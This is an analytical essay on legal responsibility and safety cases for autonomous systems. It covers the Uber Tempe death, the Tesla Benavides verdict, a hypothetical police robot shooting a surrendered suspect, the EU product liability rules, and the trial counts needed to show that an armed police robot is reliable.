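Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, faulty software in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. The press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became widely known only after investigators had spent months tracing the fault to the manufacturer. Operators are more likely to be blamed unfairly when an accident becomes public immediately, before anyone understands the machine.

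In a human-in-the-loop police system, an officer who gets one second to approve a shot has little real control, but the department can still say that a human made the decision. The false alarm at Kenwood High School shows a different problem, since the officials who reviewed it had enough time and correctly judged it to be false.

### The Uber death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was behind the wheel, employed as a safety driver to watch the system and take over if necessary. Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

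The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, found in its 2019 final report that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving, to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune, 2019), leaving Vasquez to brake in an emergency.

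The car did not warn her. Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classes it as a Level 3 vehicle, which is supposed to prompt a human to take over when it cannot handle a situation, and questions whether anyone could be expected to react instantly.

The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors. Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, though it is well known that people stop paying attention when they rarely have to intervene.

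Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so they passed the decision on charges to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), concluded in a letter that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that her office did not explain why. In September 2020 Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

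Matthias's theory fits this case poorly. Nobody could have predicted this exact collision, but pedestrians often cross away from crosswalks. Identifiable people also decided to disable the brakes and remove the second driver. The culpability gap came mostly from a lack of enforcement. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci assign some moral blame to Uber and to Arizona's authorities, who had encouraged companies to test there.

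Elish's theory fits the case better. Writing before prosecutors charged Vasquez, she expected that the safety driver might take the blame for a failure with many causes. Vasquez deserved some of that blame, but it is hard to defend charging only the person with the least power over how the car worked.

### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

In August 2025 a Miami jury divided the blame differently for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

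Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and he admitted that he had not been watching the road. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

The jury valued the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. It then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial.

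The two cases don't allow a fair comparison of how courts treat drivers and manufacturers. Vasquez faced a criminal charge, which prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt, while the Miami jury only had to find that Tesla was more likely than not responsible. Uber settled, so no jury ever heard the evidence against it. But the Miami verdict shows that a driver's carelessness does not automatically excuse the manufacturer. It also shows that a court can divide responsibility, which philosophers often overlook when they look for one person to blame.

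### A police robot shoots a man who has surrendered

Suppose an American city sends an autonomous armed robot into a car park after a robbery. An officer in a van starts the mission and has a stop button. The suspect drops his pistol and raises his hands. The robot's software still classifies him as armed, and a second later the robot shoots him. He survives but will never walk again. No reported American case matches these facts, so any answer has to draw on the law on people, roadblocks and ordinary products.

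#### The officer

A federal law known as Section 1983 lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The man would argue that the shot was an unreasonable seizure under the Fourth Amendment.

If the officer replied that she never decided to shoot him, that would be a weak defence to a seizure claim under *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989). Police had parked a lorry across an unlit road, and a man fleeing in a stolen car crashed into it and died. The Supreme Court held that the police had seized him, because they had put the lorry there to stop him and it did. Stopping a suspect with a robot sent for that purpose would probably be a seizure too.

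The man would still have to show that the officer herself acted unreasonably. Sending the robot in may have been reasonable if her department had told her that it reliably recognised surrender, but not if she had watched it ignore a surrender the week before.

Even if she did violate his rights, qualified immunity might protect her. This doctrine shields officials from paying damages unless they broke a rule that was "clearly established" at the time, which usually means a court had already ruled similar conduct unlawful. Shooting a man who has surrendered and poses no threat is clearly unlawful, but no court has said when it is unlawful to switch on a robot that might shoot him. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was lawful. If they did so here, the next officer could use the same defence.

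A criminal conviction would require stronger proof and a more culpable state of mind. Prosecutors might convict her if she had ignored the video, as Vasquez ignored the road. If she was watching and had one second to press the button, convicting her would make her a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over.

#### The department and the city

In many states a police department is legally part of the city, so the man would sue the city instead. He could sue the police chief personally, but only for the chief's own conduct, such as approving the robot despite bad test results.

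Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a plaintiff suing a city under Section 1983 must show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, not just that a city employee committed it. This may be easier with a robot than with an officer. If the city approved a setting that made all its robots fire 20 seconds after a warning, that setting would be city policy.

The case is harder if the policy forbade shooting people who had surrendered and the software made a mistake. The man would then have to prove "deliberate indifference", roughly that the city knew of an obvious danger and did nothing. Earlier failures would be the best evidence of this, so the first person such a robot shoots would have a weaker case than later victims.

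Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, so the city might have to pay even if the officer did not. But its lawyers would argue that there was no constitutional violation if everyone involved behaved reasonably. This is the closest American law comes to Matthias's gap. Courts could close it by treating the robot's shot as the city's own act, but they have not yet had to decide whether to do so.

The man could also sue for negligence under state law, where he would not need to prove a constitutional violation. Many states limit how much public bodies pay in such cases, and such a limit capped Michael Grendell's settlement in Maine.

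#### The manufacturer

Product liability would probably be the man's best route to full compensation. In most states he would have to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous, usually by pointing to a safer, practical alternative. He could propose a robot that checked again before firing, or one that needed a person's approval for each shot. He would not have to show that the manufacturer could have foreseen this particular shot.

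Anyone who builds an armed police robot must expect that suspects will surrender, so the robot's failure to recognise a surrender is among the first risks to test for. This differs from the case of Matthias's robot pet, whose maker seems blameless because nobody expected it to gallop.

The manufacturer might argue that the city had changed the settings or ignored a warning not to use the robot in poor light. A clear warning would help its defence but might not excuse a design that could have been made safer. The manufacturer might also invoke the government contractor defence, which protects companies that follow precise specifications approved by the federal government. That defence arose from cases about military equipment, and it fits poorly when a city buys a robot from a catalogue.

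#### The software supplier

Suppose a different company made the software that classified the man as armed. American courts have long disagreed about whether software by itself is a product. If a court decides it is, the supplier could be liable for a defective component, much like the maker of a faulty brake. Otherwise, the man would have to prove that the supplier was careless, which means finding out how it trained and tested the software.

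A supplier of general-purpose AI would have a better defence, especially if its terms banned use in weapons and the manufacturer had concealed what it was building. A supplier that had helped adapt the model for an armed robot would lose most of that defence. The companies' contracts may settle which of them finally pays, but they cannot take away the injured man's right to sue.

#### If a private guard company owned the robot

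Section 1983 generally does not apply to private guards unless they are exercising powers the state has given them or working closely with police. The man would lose his constitutional claim, but the company usually could not invoke qualified immunity. He could sue it for negligence or battery under ordinary state law. It would be liable for wrongs its employees committed at work, without his having to prove a company policy, and it could face punitive damages, which a city cannot under Section 1983.

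In 1967 Edward and Bertha Briney, tired of break-ins at an empty farmhouse in Iowa, rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. It hit Marvin Katko, who had come to steal old bottles and jars, in the leg. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the state's supreme court upheld an award of $30,000 to him. The Brineys were not there and did not choose the moment or the victim, but they could not use a device to do what they had no right to do in person. A spring gun is about as simple as an automated weapon can be, and its use left no gap in responsibility. It is hard to see why a company should escape responsibility because its weapon is more intelligent.

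### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's Product Liability Directive applies to products sold or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if the manufacturers were not careless, and it expressly covers software and AI. The injured man could therefore sue the supplier of the recognition software without first arguing about whether the software was a product.

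The directive also deals with Matthias's learning machine. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour stays liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It can also be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety.

Evidence should also be easier to get. If an injured person has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose what it knows. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts can make a similar presumption when a case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.

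Under the directive, a manufacturer can still avoid liability in most cases by showing that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The directive also covers only defective products. If the robot worked exactly as designed but the police should never have sent it, the man would need to sue the police under national law. The European Commission had proposed separate rules to make it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but withdrew them in 2025.

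### Compensation without blame

The American case would most likely end in a settlement, with the city and the manufacturer each paying something and admitting nothing. The officer would keep her job, and her employer would probably cover any share assigned to her, so there would be no gap in financial responsibility.

If everyone took proper care and the robot still made a rare mistake, the man should be compensated and nobody should be punished. Matthias notes that societies already share the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome because they can spare people blame for choices that had no good answer. That might apply to a hostage rescue, but it does not apply to shooting a man with his hands up.

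A settlement can also hide fault. Uber's payment to Herzberg's family did not establish who had decided to disable the brakes or whether they should have known better. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that rich companies may treat compensation as a cost of doing business, and that nobody pays for a risk that has not yet hurt anyone. The Dallas grand jury also gave no reasons for its decision. A city could avoid this by publishing an account of what went wrong even when it settles, and by refusing any confidentiality clause that would forbid this account.

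### What logs and incident reports would change

In nearly every claim against the city, the officer or the companies, the injured man would need proof that only the robot's records could provide. A useful log would keep the original video and sound, the software version and settings, each classification with its time, and every command the operator gave. It should also record what the operator could see on screen. If the picture froze two seconds before the shot, the officer had no real chance to stop it, and the log would protect her from being blamed for what the machine did.

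The original recordings matter because the robot's own summary might say only "armed suspect, force authorised", which would repeat the mistake under investigation.

Someone other than the police and the manufacturer should hold a copy of a police robot's data. In the Benavides case, Tesla said for years that it could not find important data from the crash. The plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's computer, and they used it at the trial. Tesla denied hiding the data deliberately. If the family had had less money, or the computer's memory had been damaged, the jury might have had only the driver's account.

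Incident reports would be most useful before the next shooting. If every police department had to report each time a robot failed to recognize a surrender, even when nobody was hurt, other cities could not plausibly claim they were unaware of the danger. The reports would help injured people prove deliberate indifference and give manufacturers a reason to fix the fault early. Earlier news of the broken pin abroad might have saved the soldiers killed at Lohatlha.

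Police and companies may report less if every report can become evidence against them. Aviation reduces this problem by protecting pilots who promptly report many kinds of unintentional mistake, and by investigating crashes separately. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board can investigate a death caused by a self-driving car, but no equivalent body exists for a death caused by a police robot, so the department that sent the robot out would probably be the first to investigate.

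## What a safety case for an armed police robot must show

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a robot is safe enough for a particular job. The manufacturer and the police have to make this argument before the robot starts work, whereas its logs can help establish who was at fault after it has hurt someone. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers now write them for healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI.

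### How a safety case is built

SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from a British club of safety engineers, describes a common way to draw a safety case as a diagram. Its main parts are:

- **Top goal:** the overall claim, for example that a system is acceptably safe.
- **Sub-goals:** smaller claims that together would make the top goal true.
- **Strategy:** the reason why the sub-goals are enough.
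- **Solutions:** the evidence, such as a test report.
- **Context:** the conditions in which the claim is supposed to hold.
- **Assumptions:** statements that the authors deliberately leave unsupported.

One strategy in the standard is to show that engineers have eliminated every hazard. This works only if they have identified every credible hazard. That may be reasonable to assume for a railway signal, but the hazards for a police robot include anything a drunk, ill or terrified person might do.

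The standard also recommends that reviewers argue against the case and record their doubts in the diagram. ISO/IEC 15026, an international standard for such cases, sets requirements for their structure but not for the quality of their contents, so a neat diagram of a worthless argument could comply. Reviewers should therefore be people who gain nothing from the sale.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "inability arguments", in which an AI developer argues that a model is not capable of causing the harm in question. That argument would not work for an armed police robot, because it is built to be able to hurt people. Its safety case has to rest on the robot's judgement and safeguards.

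### A robot with a Taser in a police station lobby

Suppose a city wants to put a robot with a Taser in the public lobby of a police station. The robot may fire without human approval if someone is attacking another person. The safety case's top claim is that this model, running version 1.0 of its software, is acceptably safe in this lobby with the lights on and no more than ten people present.

A safety case must define "acceptably safe" with a number. Suppose the city allows the robot to fire wrongly in fewer than 1 in 10,000 confrontations, meaning encounters in which someone shouts, fights or holds a possible weapon. The robot must also stop most real attacks, since one that never fired would meet that limit.

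The lobby was deliberately chosen as an easy place, and the safety case would not cover anywhere else. But police equipment tends to spread to new uses. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Peter Asaro notes that police created SWAT teams for bank robberies and armed riots but now use them mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. If police took the lobby robot on a drug raid, they would have no safety case for that use.

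The top claim depends on seven smaller ones.

**It detects threats.** The robot has to judge how an object is being used, because almost anything can be a weapon. Asaro points out that people carry canes, crutches and oxygen tanks, which a robot should treat as weapons only when someone is using them that way. Good evidence would come from trials that mix staged attacks with innocent scenes that resemble them and count wrongful shots and missed attacks separately. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that driving records that lump the two kinds of error together can lead to dangerous overestimates of the software's reliability, even when assessors try to use the records cautiously. Current evidence comes from school gun detectors whose alarms are mostly false and from tests of whether language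 models can foresee household injuries.

**It recognises compliance and surrender.** The robot has to keep checking for surrender until it fires and throughout the shock. A Taser normally delivers current for about five seconds, so unlike a bullet it can be stopped partway. The trials should include people who give up half a second before the shot, who cannot raise an arm, or who are deaf. Some people will pretend to surrender, but Asaro argues that the robot must still give every suspect the chance. South Korea's sentry gun reportedly recognises raised hands, but no error rate is public.

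**It chooses proportionate force.** No set of correct answers exists to test this against. The city could ask a panel of officers, lawyers and residents to judge recorded encounters separately, and require the robot not to fire wherever they disagreed. Officers' actual decisions would be a poor standard. In Truthdig's *Killer Robots Pose Potential Problems for Future Policing*, the law professor Ryan Calo says police already tend to overuse Tasers because they expect the suspect to survive. Asaro thinks a robot that can predict where a blow will land should try to block it or stand in the way before hurting anyone. On that view, a more capable robot would be justified in firing less often. The nearest evidence comes from tests of whether language models follow written safety rules.

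**It fails safely.** If a camera goes dark or the computer freezes, a separate circuit should cut power to the Taser. This is the easiest claim to support, because engineers can cause faults on purpose with nobody in the room. At one fault a minute, day and night, 30,000 trials would take three weeks. Driverless cars offer a suitable design, in which a second system checks the main one and can switch to a safer fallback.

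**A person can override it.** Remote stop buttons exist, but an operator who takes two seconds to notice a mistake and press one cannot prevent a shot fired after one second. The maker would have to time operators near the end of a dull shift, when their attention has drifted, and make the robot's warning before firing last longer than the slowest response.

**It is secure.** A period without incidents is weak evidence of security, because hackers look for flaws that normal use doesn't reveal. The city should pay independent teams to try to hack the robot, and the firing circuit should not accept commands from the internet. *Policing Police Robots* lists cars, insulin monitors and refrigerators among the other connected devices that security researchers have found ways to hack.

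**The police keep monitoring it.** They would need to review every shot and near-shot, and decide in advance what would make them withdraw the robot. If its true rate of wrongful shots were 1 in 10,000 confrontations, the chance of one in the first 100 would be about 1%, so a wrongful shot that early would be a good reason to withdraw it.

Reviewers also could not count a Taser shot as a success just because the man lay harmlessly on the floor afterward, since he may have been harmless before it. Salako and Muhammad similarly note that if a car brakes and nothing bad happens, this does not prove that it needed to brake. The reviewers would have to judge the shot from the recording up to the moment of firing.

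### How many trials are enough?

A robot that gets through 100 trials without a mistake could still have a failure rate as high as 3%. This follows from a simple rule that *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. After *n* cases without the complication, the upper 95% limit on its risk is about 3/*n*.

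The rule comes from the chance of *n* clean trials in a row, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent. The upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the limit is close to 3/*n*.

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the lobby robot needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to about 47,000.

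Even a robot twice as good as the city requires, with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, would probably fail this test, because it would have only a 22% chance of 30,000 clean trials. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%. The maker therefore needs a robot far better than the target to have a good chance of proving that it meets the target.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. The research organisation RAND calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives an example in which prior evidence about the car reduces this to 69 million. The maker of a police robot could also use evidence from the robot's design and from component tests, but evidence that has little bearing on how the robot judges people,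 such as proof that its brakes work, would not help much.

One flaw in the software could affect every police station that bought it, so it is fair to require the robot to pass 30,000 tests even though no officer has to.

#### What counts as a trial

Errors in successive camera pictures are not independent, so a maker should not count each picture as a trial. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would reach 30,000 in under 17 minutes. Salako and Muhammad count each decision instead of each camera reading, and warn that even successive decisions may be linked. For the lobby robot, it would be safer to count each whole encounter as one trial.

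The number of different people in a test matters too. Suppose the software misreads people with an unusual way of walking, who make up 1 in 1,000 of the public. A test with 50 actors would have a 95% chance of including none of them, however many scenes the actors performed.

### Why staged encounters may mislead

Actors know they are in a test. They have usually heard the instructions, they are sober, and they do not believe the robot is about to hurt them. The designers also choose the scenes, so the test omits whatever they failed to imagine.

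The test may also have the wrong mix of easy and hard encounters. Suppose the robot fires wrongly in 1 of 100,000 easy encounters but in 1 of 100 hard ones, such as when someone is having a seizure. If 1 in 1,000 staged encounters is hard, its overall error rate in the test will be about 1 in 50,000, well within the city's limit. If 1 in 20 is hard in the real lobby, the same robot's error rate there will be about 1 in 2,000, roughly 25 times as high.

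An average can also hide unfairness. If deaf people using sign language were involved in 1 confrontation in 1,000, a robot could wrongly shock 1 in 20 of them and add only 1 in 20,000 to its overall rate of wrongful shocks. The city would need separate results for the groups most likely to be misread, and the 3/*n* rule applies to each group.

Asaro also raises the problem that a prediction can help make itself true. If a robot predicts violence and starts shouting orders, a confused person may panic and push it. Tests with actors following a script will not reveal this problem.

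One partial solution is to put the robot in a real lobby with its Taser disconnected and record when it would have fired. This would test it on real people's behaviour, up to the moment of the imaginary shot. But serious confrontations in one lobby are rare. At one a week, recording 30,000 would take nearly 600 years, so the city would need recordings from hundreds of stations as well as staged trials.

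### Why an update can void the evidence

If the maker stages 100 encounters a day, 30,000 will take 300 days. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months, so by the end of the trials the robot's software would be out of date. If the maker installed a newer model, it would be selling an untested robot.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a way to keep some of the old evidence rather than all or none of it. In their example, a driverless car with a clean winter record starts driving in summer. If the assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, then under cautious assumptions 1,000 clean winter scenarios count as about 120 clean summer ones.

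That result is for a change of season with the same software, and the paper leaves software updates to later work. Updates are probably harder, because an update that fixes one fault can introduce another in a situation that used to be safe. A maker who says version 1.1 is "no worse" needs evidence for that too.

It would help to keep the Taser's control software separate and change it rarely. The maker could also run each new version on recordings of every earlier trial, which is inexpensive. But if the new version speaks or moves differently, the recordings cannot show how the person would have reacted.

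### The case for a robot that has no fear

The best argument for arming robots comes from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who was writing about soldiers. Arkin (2015) thinks civilians are killed so often in war that machines could do better. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain and take far more risk than a soldier to find out whether someone is hostile. It also feels no anger, and it may avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of fitting new facts into the story a person already expects. That habit contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

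Arkin wants such robots to behave better than people do on the battlefield, but he does not expect them to be perfect. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopt the same standard in *Autonomous Military Robotics*. Arkin would use these robots only for narrow missions, alongside soldiers and with a way for people to override them. He also supports a moratorium until researchers can show that the robots would save civilian lives.

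The argument seems to fit police even better, because American officers often justify a shooting by saying they feared for their lives. Welinder suggests in *Police Robots Could Reduce the Use of Deadly Force* that a robot could make threats less immediate, so that police could arrest people with less force and more suspects would live to stand trial.

#### How often human officers get it wrong

Mapping Police Violence, a group that compiles deaths from news reports and public records, counted more than 1,300 people killed by American police in 2024. Many of those people were armed and some were shooting at others, so the figure is not a count of mistakes. But even a modest improvement would save many lives.

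A safety case must also state which kinds of encounter its error rate covers, because a rate that sounds excellent for violent confrontations would be terrible for traffic stops. According to the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, roughly 50 million people a year have some contact with the police, or about 38,000 for each person killed. Most of those contacts are harmless conversations. If robots handled all of them and wrongly fired a Taser at someone in 1 of every 10,000, that would be 5,000 people a year. The lobby robot would have to wrongly use force on people who have surrendered less often than officers do, but nobody keeps a reliable national count of how often officers do this.

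In 2012 the Dutch researchers Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans had 36 police officers react to suspects on a screen, who either fired a gun or surrendered. In some rounds, a small cannon could shoot plastic pellets at the officers. The officers shot more surrendering suspects in those rounds. They looked in the same places whether or not the cannon was on, so they seem to have been acting more on what they expected than on what they saw.

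Officers' expectations affect whether they shoot. The criminologist Paul Taylor tested 306 American officers in a simulator, where a man pulled a phone from his pocket. More than half of the officers shot him if the dispatcher had said he seemed to have a gun, compared with fewer than a third if the dispatcher had not mentioned one.

Training helps, however. Joshua Correll and colleagues found in 2007 that police officers were faster and more accurate than members of the public at deciding whether to shoot in a video game. Both groups showed racial bias in how quickly they reacted, but the officers' final decisions were less biased. A city should therefore compare a robot with well-trained officers, because it could spend the same money on training.

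#### What the experiments support

The Dutch experiment supports Arkin's point about fear, but it does not show that software should make the decision. The same officers made fewer mistakes when nothing was shooting at them. An operator who controls a robot from another room already has that advantage.

Taylor's result is a warning for autonomous robots too. A robot may receive the same false report from the dispatcher, and language models can also explain away evidence that contradicts what they have been told. The maker would have to test whether the robot avoids scenario fulfilment, as Arkin hopes machines will.

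Applying the argument to police raises a deeper difficulty. If a robot has no right of self-defence, as Asaro argues, it may use serious force only when a person is in danger. It can wait when only it is at risk, but it needs a weapon only in emergencies such as a stabbing, when it can't wait. The great benefit of a fearless robot comes from encounters where it does nothing violent, and an unarmed robot could provide most of that benefit.

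### Asaro's reply

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) calls the task of designing a robot that may hurt people on purpose the "deadly design problem". He accepts that a system might learn to recognise raised hands, but objects that lawful force requires much more than recognising gestures.

Force is lawful only against a threat, and in Asaro's view a threat requires an intention to do harm. To recognise a threat, the robot has to know what a person's movement means at that point in the encounter, which requires some idea of what the person is thinking. In 2016, Asaro thought this was nearly impossible for any foreseeable machine.

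He gives the example of Rodney King, whom Los Angeles police beat in 1991. At the officers' trial, expert witnesses went through the video frame by frame and treated a movement of King's ankle as a sign that he meant to get up and fight. An officer had just hit him, so the movement could as easily have been a reflex, which would have looked the same.

This example also shows people misreading a movement, so it doesn't prove that machines would do worse. It is a stronger objection to training a robot on police judgements, because the robot would learn the experts' mistakes along with their skill.

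Asaro also distinguishes between predicting what people usually do and knowing what one person will do. Software might calculate that nine in ten people who make a certain movement are reaching for a weapon, but the person facing the robot may be the tenth. Officers have the same difficulty because they also generalise from experience, and American law requires them to act reasonably but doesn't require certainty.

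His view of the technology has held up less well. Current models can follow a conversation, ask a man what he is holding and take his answer into account. A police department does not have to settle the philosophical question of whether they understand him as a person would, provided the robot reliably acts as if it does. The 30,000 trials are meant to test that reliability, but nobody has run them.

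### Could any error rate be low enough?

Some people would object even to a robot that passed every trial. Asaro thinks software treats a person as a set of features and probabilities, and so as an object. Traffic cameras do this too, but a driver who sped to get a woman in labour to hospital can explain that afterwards, when the fine can still be cancelled.

Christof Heyns's argument from dignity leads to the same conclusion. Most of the debate is about killing, and *Autonomous Force Beyond Armed Conflict* (2023) argues that this focus is poor preparation for thinking about autonomous weapons in police work. If the robot carries a Taser, the dignity objection has to rest on pain, humiliation and the risk of injury, so it is somewhat weaker. The person under attack also has rights. If the robot were better than any available officer at stopping a stabbing, the victim could fairly ask why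 the attacker's dignity should come first.

No test result can settle this disagreement. A city should therefore decide whether it accepts the objection before it pays for the trials, because accepting it would make them pointless.

The Policing Project wants a moratorium on all force by police robots, including less-lethal force, partly because oversight of the police is weak and the law often shields them from liability. It also wants more research into how armed robots affect people. Better oversight and better evidence could remove both reasons for the moratorium. In effect, the Policing Project would add an eighth claim to the safety case, that the department using the robot will be held accountable for misusing it, which the manufacturer cannot prove.

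Asaro and Arkin both want a moratorium. Arkin would lift it once robots proved better than people at protecting the innocent, while Asaro wants researchers to consider laws that would make it permanent.

### Remote control, human approval and full autonomy

The lobby robot could have the same body and the same Taser under three different arrangements.

| | Remote control | Human approval | Full autonomy |
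|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the suspect | An operator, by video | Software proposes a shot and a person decides | Software |
| Hardest thing to prove | The operator sees and hears enough | People reject the software's bad proposals | The software's judgement is good enough |
| Likely mistake | Acting on a poor picture, or using force because it is easy | Agreeing without really checking | Repeating the same error in every robot |
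| If the connection fails | The robot cannot fire | The robot cannot fire | The robot can still fire |

A remote-controlled robot has the simplest safety case. The maker has to show that the operator's picture is clear, that the robot follows the operator's commands and that it stops when the connection fails. The police already have ways to train and judge the operator. To find out whether police use force more often when it is easier to use, the city would have to count how often they fire Tasers before and after the robot arrives.

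Requiring human approval is safer than full autonomy only if the operator is willing to reject the robot's proposals. The police could measure this by mixing false proposals into the operator's work. If operators rejected 300 in a row, the 3/*n* rule would put their rate of wrongly agreeing below about 1%, provided they stayed as alert as they were during the test.

Full autonomy needs by far the most evidence. It lets the robot act faster and without a connection, which could matter if an attacker was stabbing someone in a basement with no signal, but would seldom matter in a police station with a wired connection and officers behind the counter. A city that wanted autonomy would need to show that the robot was safe and that a remote operator would have been too slow in enough real attacks to justify the extra risk.

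Software could also be useful for preventing shots. Arkin suggests that machines might decide when *not* to fire. The lobby robot's operator could choose to shoot, and the software could block the shot if it detected empty hands. If operators wrongly fired in 1 confrontation in 100, and the software missed 1 in 100 of those mistakes, only 1 confrontation in 10,000 would end in a wrongful shot. Supporting each 1-in-100 figure would take about 300 trials without an error, compared with about 30,000 to support the 1-in-10,000 figure directly.

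The software must miss no more than 1 in 100 of the cases the operator got wrong. If both rely on the same blurred camera, they will often make the same mistake. The maker would need to test the software on operators' actual errors, and preferably give it a different sensor. The software could also block a shot that would have saved someone, so the city would have to count those failures too.
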